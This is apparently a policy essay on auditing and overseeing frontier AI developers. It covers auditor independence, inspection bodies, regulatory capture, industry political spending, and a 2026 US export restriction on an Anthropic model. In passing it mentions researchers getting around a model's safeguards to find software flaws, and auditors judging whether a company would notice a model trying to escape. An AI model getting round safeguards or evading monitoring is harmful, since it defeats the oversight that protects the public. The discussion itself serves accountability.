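Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels infeasible. METR's access at Anthropic, which began later that year, has some features of AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor would also have the authority to examine anything it chose.

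Audits at the lower levels can catch careless companies but not dishonest ones. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so a clean report is weak evidence about a developer with billions of dollars at stake. The Illinois Act doesn't say which level an audit must reach, which gives a developer that wants to save money and trouble a reason to choose the shallowest audit the law allows.

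Brundage and colleagues also propose stricter independence rules than Illinois adopted. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they held. Auditors could not sell consulting to companies they audit, and people moving in either direction between an auditor and a developer would face a cooling-off period. If the cooling-off period excluded too many experts, a recent employee could still do a narrow technical task on an audit led by someone else.

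Brundage and colleagues would also stop auditors from depending heavily on one client. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees commonly raises concern. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients to keep each at 10% or less, and there may not be ten developers large enough to need an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Another solution is to stop clients from paying auditors directly, and they wanted progress on that by the end of 2026.

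Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain business if audits became compulsory, so their case for more auditing deserves careful scrutiny. But their strict rules for auditors are more credible because their own employers would have to follow them.

### Should the auditors be public or private?

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares how nine industries, nearly all in the US, divide audits between governments and private firms. It covers civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

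Governments tend to do more of the auditing themselves where an accident could be terrible, the information is sensitive and a few large companies dominate. Government staff judge the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, for example. Private firms do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, because there are too many for officials to examine and each mistake usually does less harm.

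From these cases, Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. This depends on how severe and uncertain the risk is, how hard it is to verify the company's claims and how sensitive the evidence is. A company should choose its own auditor only if experts understand the risk well and the tests are standard.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms.
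3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers. It could be a public body, a private auditor that a public body appoints, a private auditor that the company selects, or the company's own staff.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings and concern severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Private auditors could check a company's management and security, and run standard tests through an API, under public supervision. By this rule, private auditors suit the Illinois audits fairly well, since those audits mostly concern management, but the public supervision is missing.

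The comparison shows what governments do, which may not be what works best. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the audits were effective, and some of their measures are crude. For example, they judged how much the public cares about each industry's risks by counting news search results. Still, their reasoning about severe dangers is persuasive. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may produce dangerous instructions, so it is better if only a few people, vetted by governments, see the results.

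Staffing is a serious obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a country like the US would need hundreds of people. They based this on an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the industry is now far larger. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart had substantially fewer resources. Until governments can hire more people, they may have to appoint private specialists for much of the sensitive work too.

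### Licensed verifiers in California

California will certify auditors but won't require anyone to use them. Its SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that these verifiers may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements and poor security. Verifiers must report changes in their funding every year, but the law doesn't require the agency to re-examine any of their audits.

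Earlier versions of the bill offered developers strong legal protection for certified models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises another version, which would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

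Legislators were right to drop the immunity. It could have saved a developer billions of dollars after a disaster, so developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier. But without a reward or a legal duty, they have little reason to hire one. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor and California will license auditors, so Illinois could easily improve its law by accepting only those that California has designated.

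### Auditors on the company's own staff

Annual audits can miss a lot in a company that releases several models a year. Internal auditors, who are standard at listed companies and banks, could fill some of the gaps. They work for the company but report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways to staff such a team: with employees, with an outside firm, or with an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists.

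Gomez and colleagues think the mixed team is the most flexible. The chief auditor can see the most secret material and knows how the company works, while the specialists bring skills and some independence from the company. The team could also start an unplanned review after an incident and report to the board within about six to eight weeks.

Such a team should test whether safety rules work in practice, because an internal auditor who only reads the policies can miss serious problems. Before hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017, it had formal lists of risks and policies for handling incidents, but had left a known software flaw unrepaired.

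Internal auditors are useful to directors, who otherwise depend on managers for most of their evidence. Internal auditors can't replace outside ones, because they work for the company and the public rarely sees their reports. They may also have to judge systems they helped build, unless the company bars them from auditing their old work for a time. The board should set the chief internal auditor's pay and decide whether to dismiss them, since an auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive has a reason to go easy on the chief executive's favourite project.

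### Who inspects the inspectors?

Accounting already has a body that inspects auditors. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. Accounting firms must register with it before auditing companies listed in the US. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

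PCAOB inspectors choose some audits to review because they look risky and others at random. They read the auditor's working papers, question the staff and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023 they found significant failings in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors seek out risky ones. The PCAOB can fine a firm or stop it from auditing listed companies. Its public reports don't name the clients, and it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

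Listed companies pay most of the PCAOB's costs through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value, and brokers pay the rest. An accounting firm therefore can't punish a strict inspector by withholding money. These fees pay only for the inspectors, and companies still pay their own auditors.

Inspection seems to improve audits. Some foreign countries let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect their auditors, while others refused. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups and found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

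But the inspectors needed guarding too. In 2015 Brian Sweet, who had helped the PCAOB inspect the accounting firm KPMG, went to work for KPMG and took confidential inspection plans with him. KPMG had done badly in recent inspections. Over the next two years, Sweet and another former PCAOB employee passed on lists of the KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of this information came from a man who still worked at the PCAOB and, according to prosecutors, wanted a job at KPMG. Partners at KPMG used the lists to go back over those audits before the inspectors arrived.

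The scheme came to light in early 2017 because a KPMG partner heard about one of the lists and reported it, not because the PCAOB uncovered it. Prosecutors charged six people the next year, and KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over the leaks and over cheating on its internal training exams.

The KPMG case involved both the revolving door and a weakness in the inspections. The leaked lists were useful because KPMG could still improve its files after learning which ones the inspectors would read. If auditors had to submit a locked copy of their files before anyone drew up the list, a leak would be much less useful.

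The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB, appoints its five members and approves its budget. The SEC replaced all five members at the end of 2017, and pushed out the chair in 2021 and again in 2025, each time within months of a new president from the other party taking office. The power to remove members lets the SEC deal with a failing board but also exposes the board to politics.

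Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors. It would accredit them, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. To make capture harder, they suggest that several governments appoint and remove its members, that its funding come from varied sources, and that many members come from outside both AI and auditing. These are sensible precautions, although governments that disagree about AI could leave seats empty for years.

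### Moving the Gujarat reforms to AI

Gujarat's reforms of factory auditing sharply reduced false reports by changing who chose and paid the auditors, who checked their work, and how much they earned for accuracy. AI auditing differs in ways that affect each of these changes.

#### Random assignment

A lottery needs enough auditors to draw from. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people in the world worked full-time on testing frontier AI for safety, many of them in government institutes. Excluding organisations with a conflict of interest might leave only two or three candidates for each developer.

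Auditors also have different skills, so a simple lottery might send a biology team to investigate deception. Drawing only the lead auditor by lot and letting it hire specialists would be better. The assignment should last about five years, because an auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems. In Italy, companies had worse audits in the first three years after changing auditors.

#### A common fund

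The common fund should be the easiest reform to copy. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the state's costs of running the Act, and it could collect money for audits the same way.

Gujarat had hundreds of factories, but a fund for AI audits might depend on six companies, one of which might pay 40% of the total. That company could lobby legislators to keep the fee too low for proper tests. The fee is also hard to set because an audit could cost anywhere from $300,000 to several million dollars.

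Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could also pay for audits, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer has a financial stake only in the losses it has promised to cover. If its policy pays at most $1 billion, a $100 billion accident costs it no more than a $1 billion one.

#### Back-checks

Tests of an AI model are harder to repeat than measurements of soot from a chimney. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and skilled testers can get it to do things that other testers can't. If a second team finds a danger that the first missed, the first may have been dishonest, unlucky or less skilled.

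Test scores are easier to check than judgements. Suppose an auditor reports that a model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks, and another team runs the same tasks on a saved copy of the model. If that team counts 15, chance could easily explain the difference, but if it counts 45, the auditor would need to explain the gap. To check a judgement such as "this company would notice if its model tried to escape", a second team needs to study the evidence and reach its own view before reading the auditor's.

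Each back-check also gives more people access to secrets. A government laboratory would be well suited to do the back-checks, because its staff could get security clearance and it wouldn't compete for the audits.

#### Pay for accuracy

Gujarat paid auditors more when their readings matched the back-checks. Doing this for judgements about AI could be harmful, because auditors would earn the most by guessing what the second team would think. If both teams shared a mistaken view, the fund would reward them for it. Paying auditors for each danger they found would encourage false alarms.

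The bonus should therefore depend only on results that another team can repeat. The laboratory could also hide flaws in openly available models and pay auditors for finding them. It wouldn't need a developer's help, so no developer could leak the answers. Auditors would know they were being tested, so the test would measure their skill better than their honesty.

The fund should set a fixed standard that all the AI auditors could meet. Gujarat ranked its auditors against each other, but with only four or five AI auditors, a ranking would depend too much on luck.

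### A scheme in numbers

Suppose that six developers need audits, that their combined revenue is $200 billion a year, and that an oversight body has licensed five audit organisations. A workable scheme could run as follows, with all figures invented:

1. The oversight body excludes auditors that have a conflict of interest with a developer and draws that developer's lead auditor by lot for five years. The developer may object only by documenting another conflict.
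2. The auditor's fee is $3 million a year. The fund pays $2.4 million when the auditor delivers the report and up to $600,000 after the back-check.
3. The developer saves a copy of every model the auditor tests and registers a digital fingerprint of it, so that nobody can swap it later.
4. After the auditor has submitted a locked report, a government laboratory repeats every test that cleared a model of a severe danger, along with a random 10% of the others.
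5. The oversight body receives both sets of results in full and publishes any serious disagreement, leaving out only dangerous details.

The audits would cost $18 million a year. If the laboratory needed $1 million for each developer and the oversight body employed 30 people at $400,000 each, the total would be $36 million, or 0.018% of the developers' revenue. If fees were proportional to revenue, a developer earning $500 million would pay $90,000 and one earning $80 billion would pay $14.4 million.

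Repeating all the tests for severe dangers is worth the extra cost. Suppose the laboratory would notice a hidden dangerous result 70% of the time when it repeated the test, and an auditor caught hiding one would lose its licence and $10 million in future profits. Repeating a random 10% of these tests would give an auditor who hid a result a 7% chance of being caught and an expected loss of $700,000, while repeating all of them would raise the expected loss to $7 million.

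A developer could still offer more than $7 million, so the law should also threaten individual auditors with prosecution and reward employees who report a deal. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding people who expose hidden computing or theft. It would also help if the developer didn't know which laboratory staff were repeating the tests.

Fines for developers would also have to rise, since even honest audits did little in Gujarat where penalties were unlikely. If a developer expects to earn $100 million by releasing a model a month before its own safety framework allows, Illinois's maximum fine of $3 million won't deter it, however good the auditor is.

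## Can governments be trusted to oversee AI developers?

People can reasonably trust a government to oversee AI developers only if courts, legislators and journalists can see what its officials decide and why. A government can force a developer to hand over evidence or withdraw a model, but its officials may come to serve the industry they regulate or use their power over it for political ends. In 2026 the US government gave critics reason to fear both.

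### How an industry captures its regulator

George Stigler, the economist who wrote with Becker on paying enforcers, set out the best-known theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Politicians can offer an industry subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. In return, the industry gives them votes and money. One of Stigler's examples was US states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

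The public loses this exchange because its members have little reason to organise. Suppose a rule is worth a total of $2 billion a year to five AI developers and costs 250 million people $10 a year each. The public loses $2.5 billion a year, $500 million more than the developers gain. But each developer gains $400 million on average and can afford full-time lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend a day studying AI law to save $10.

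Stigler's theory also explains why a large company might ask for regulation. A licence that costs $50 million a year is trivial for a developer worth a trillion dollars but could put a start-up out of business. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would ask for similar rules, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motive.

Companies can also capture regulators through the information they provide. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a related problem in 2010, in which companies send an agency so much technical material that only paid specialists can follow the argument.

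A plan that OpenAI published in June 2026 shows how this could happen in AI. Under the plan, the US government's testing centre would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the government could acquire the staff and access it needs by itself, so working with the companies is a choice made to save time. She also warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most.

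Cultural capture happens when regulators adopt the industry's outlook. The law professor James Kwak, writing about banking in 2013, argued that it occurs because regulators identify with the people they regulate, admire their status or know them socially. The deference that Beim found at the New York Fed fits this description. AI oversight is probably vulnerable too, because many officials, evaluators and developers have worked together.

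Groups other than developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry among the groups whose income AI threatens. A regulator captured by one of them would be too strict, and would probably justify its strictness on safety grounds.

### How strong is the evidence of capture?

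Daniel Carpenter and David Moss replied to this tradition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They complained that scholars often see a rule that suits an industry and conclude that the industry must have bought it. They ask anyone alleging capture to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could dispute it.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
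3. That the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused it.

California's SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, shows how hard this test is to meet. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The companies' intentions and actions are on record, which meets part of the third requirement. The veto is consistent with capture but doesn't establish it, because people who worry about AI still disagree over whether the bill was a good one, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, including that the bill singled out models by size instead of by how people would use them.

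Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. Stigler's followers tended to recommend abolishing captured agencies, which makes sense only if the capture is strong. Repairing the agency is better when capture is weak, and the book describes ways to do it. Texas, for example, pays a public office to argue for consumers in disputes over insurance rates, so that the regulator hears from someone other than insurers. Something similar could work for AI if the office could afford to hire people who understand the models.

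Requiring proof of regulatory capture has a drawback, because capture through friendship or shared assumptions leaves little evidence. A standard of proof that suits historians, who can wait for archives to open, may be too strict for legislators designing an agency. Legislators can forbid an official to own shares in the companies she tests without first proving that she is captured.

In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials think about, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These counts reflect which methods experts notice and don't measure how often the methods work. The study is still useful because the most common answer was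 agenda-setting rather than money. A company that persuades officials to worry only about distant catastrophes, or only about losing to China, may never need to lobby against a particular rule.

### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on US campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

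The industry is split into two camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

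Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

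Direct lobbying is much cheaper. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million to lobby the federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Those figures are two years old and probably well below what the companies spend now.

The election results fit poorly with a simple version of Stigler's theory, in which money buys favourable rules. His theory works best when an industry wants one thing and the public isn't paying attention, and neither was true here. But losing races doesn't prove that the money had no effect. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Money given to a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it may get the donor a meeting afterwards. Other legislators also saw that writing an AI law hurt Bores.

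### From a voluntary framework to an export ban

An overseer can also betray the public by using its power to reward friends and punish enemies. In 1972 President Nixon's staff gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate, and he refused. Congress later made it a crime for a president or White House staff to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer. No similar law stops them from asking officials to test or delay a particular company's AI model.

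On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to write secret tests of new models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models the order covers. It also told them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security noted that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without authority from Congress.

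Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, and only selected organisations could use Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

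Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same flaws, a result in which Anthropic had an obvious interest. The company also says that government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

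Commerce's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce took a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, and applied it to foreigners from every country. Export law also covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone who types a question into Fable sees an answer, not the model's code or weights, and Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply is that a foreign company could copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough answers.

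An AI customer sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to rule. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July. If the two models earned a hypothetical $50 million a day, 18 days offline would have cost $900 million, or 300 times the largest fine under Illinois's audit law. An official who can impose such a loss by letter, without publishing reasons, has great power to demand favours.

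#### Was the order political?

There were grounds for suspicion. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. An article from the libertarian R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026), quotes the institute's Adam Thierer, who thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic".

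Other facts suggest that the government had a real security worry. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which would hardly want to ruin the company. The government lifted the controls within three weeks. It also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in late June, and allowed a full launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, is very critical of the president but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

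I don't think outsiders can settle the question, and that is itself a failure of oversight. If officials had published a threshold in advance and shown that Fable crossed it, they could have answered the charge of revenge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after customers were already using the model.

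The episode may also have made capture more likely. To improve its relations with the government, Anthropic promised it earlier access to models, staff to work alongside its evaluators and a "significant compute allocation" for its tests. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not easily withstand a hostile administration. Government evaluators who rely on a company's engineers and computers are less independent of it, even if the company offered that help under pressure.

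### The framework nobody can read

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but has not published it. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without answers to these basic questions, a developer can't plan a release, and a journalist can't tell whether officials are treating two companies alike.

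Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under freedom-of-information law on 7 August and then sued. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October it withheld another 30 records in full, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). It cited exemptions for classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

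Some secrecy is justified, because criminals might learn from published hacking tests and developers could train their models to pass them. But a framework also has to settle who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can appeal, and publishing those rules would not help hackers. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, gives a hypothetical example of what secrecy could hide. An administration could name its own party's national committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a powerful model before an election, and leave out the other party's.

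Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the administration to replace case-by-case approval with a codified process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

In October, Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of them, Scott Kupor, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, his old job does not prove capture. But the Force's plans deserve watching. Its head may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Stigler would have expected the largest companies to write standards that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

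### Three government institutes compared

Specialised institutes do much of the technical work of government oversight. The US center began as the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission has the AI Office.

| | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office |
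|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Commerce Department | Science and technology ministry | European Commission |
| Own power over releases | None | None | The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model |
| Appointment and removal of the head | Up to the administration | A civil servant in a ministry | A Commission official, whom it can reassign |
| Budget | Congress funds the parent agency each year | The ministry allocates it | Part of the EU budget |
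| Pay | Federal scales, mostly below $200,000 | Up to about £145,000 in advertised technical posts | EU civil service scales |
| Staff shareholdings | Staff must stay out of matters affecting their own holdings | Staff must declare relevant interests | Staff may not hold stakes in supervised companies that could impair their independence |
| Later jobs | Limits on lobbying former colleagues, but no general ban on joining a developer | Officials may need approval for up to two years | Staff must give notice for two years, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with their work |

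None of the three heads has a long fixed term like that of the official who audits US federal spending. This matters most in the United States, where the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. White House officials had also asked its staff to report to them informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This is worrying because informal reporting leaves few records of what the White House asked for. An evaluator with no permanent director to protect her may find it hard to refuse a request to evaluate one company more harshly.

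The EU has the strongest rules on officials' shares and later jobs, and only its institute, of the three, belongs to a body with its own legal power over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, so the Commission has to give reasons that judges will accept. But the AI Office also has the job of promoting European AI, which may make it reluctant to punish the industry. Most of the companies it supervises are American, which also exposes it to pressure from the US government.

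Britain's institute tests models only when their developers agree, so it has little power to abuse or to use against a company that stops cooperating. In all three places, a skilled evaluator could earn several times as much at a developer, and the American rules mostly don't stop her from taking the job.

### What state laws add

California and New York have passed laws that rely less on any single agency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Because the framework is public, a journalist, a rival or a former employee can point out when a company breaks its promises, and a captured official who ignores them still can't easily silence them.

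Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. The reports are less public than the frameworks. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, so outsiders must trust the officials who write them. Having two states receive reports helps, because one can act if the other doesn't.

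California also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, so an employee who suspects that one authority is too close to the company can choose another. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and brief directors on its use every quarter.

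The protection covers only staff whose job involves safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may have to rely on weaker general laws. It also doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper. RAISE has no equivalent section, though New York's labour law already protects workers who report a substantial danger to public safety. Still, whistleblowers can tell governments and evaluators what a company chose not to show them, which is the information they most often lack.

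The penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The companies also write their own frameworks and decide what to redact. In a review of OpenAI's similar federal plan, Khan suggests giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy and letting someone else settle disputes over redactions.

Congress could also override these state laws with federal rules, which OpenAI's plan and Leading the Future both favour. One national standard would be simpler for companies, but Khan warns that Congress could abolish the state laws years before federal tests and auditors are ready. A single standard would also leave the public depending on one government, which is risky when that government's own testing centre has stopped publishing.

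### Compulsion and a public mandate

The main argument for government oversight is that a developer can't opt out of it. Anthropic could end METR's access, and the company's founders and employees could together overrule its trust, but it obeyed the Commerce Department within hours. Attorneys general were likewise able to get OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control because they had legal authority over it.

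Compelling a company to provide evidence is much less dangerous than compelling it to stop. An official who abuses the power to demand test results can waste a company's time or leak its secrets, while one who abuses the power to block a release can ruin the company. OpenAI's plan would require developers to submit models for testing but would let them release the models whatever the result, or if the testers missed a deadline. A company could then defeat oversight by persuading Congress to keep the testing centre short of staff. Anthropic has proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release that fails its tests, which would close that loophole but also give a vindictive administration a more powerful way to punish companies.

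Governments also have a mandate that company-appointed trustees and donor-funded evaluators lack, because voters can remove the people in charge. But elections, James Mill's answer to the problem of guarding the guardians, work only for what voters can see. Voters saw data centres being built near their homes and voted against them, but they can't judge a testing framework that the government won't publish. People in other countries face many of the same dangers and have no vote.

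Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review, and possibly let Congress vote to overrule the decision. The government could still act quickly in an emergency. Anthropic said that the model restricted in June was no more capable of the reported task than several others still on sale. Under Conner's proposal, the Commerce Department would have had to show that this was wrong or explain why it considered that model too dangerous for foreigners while the others remained on sale.
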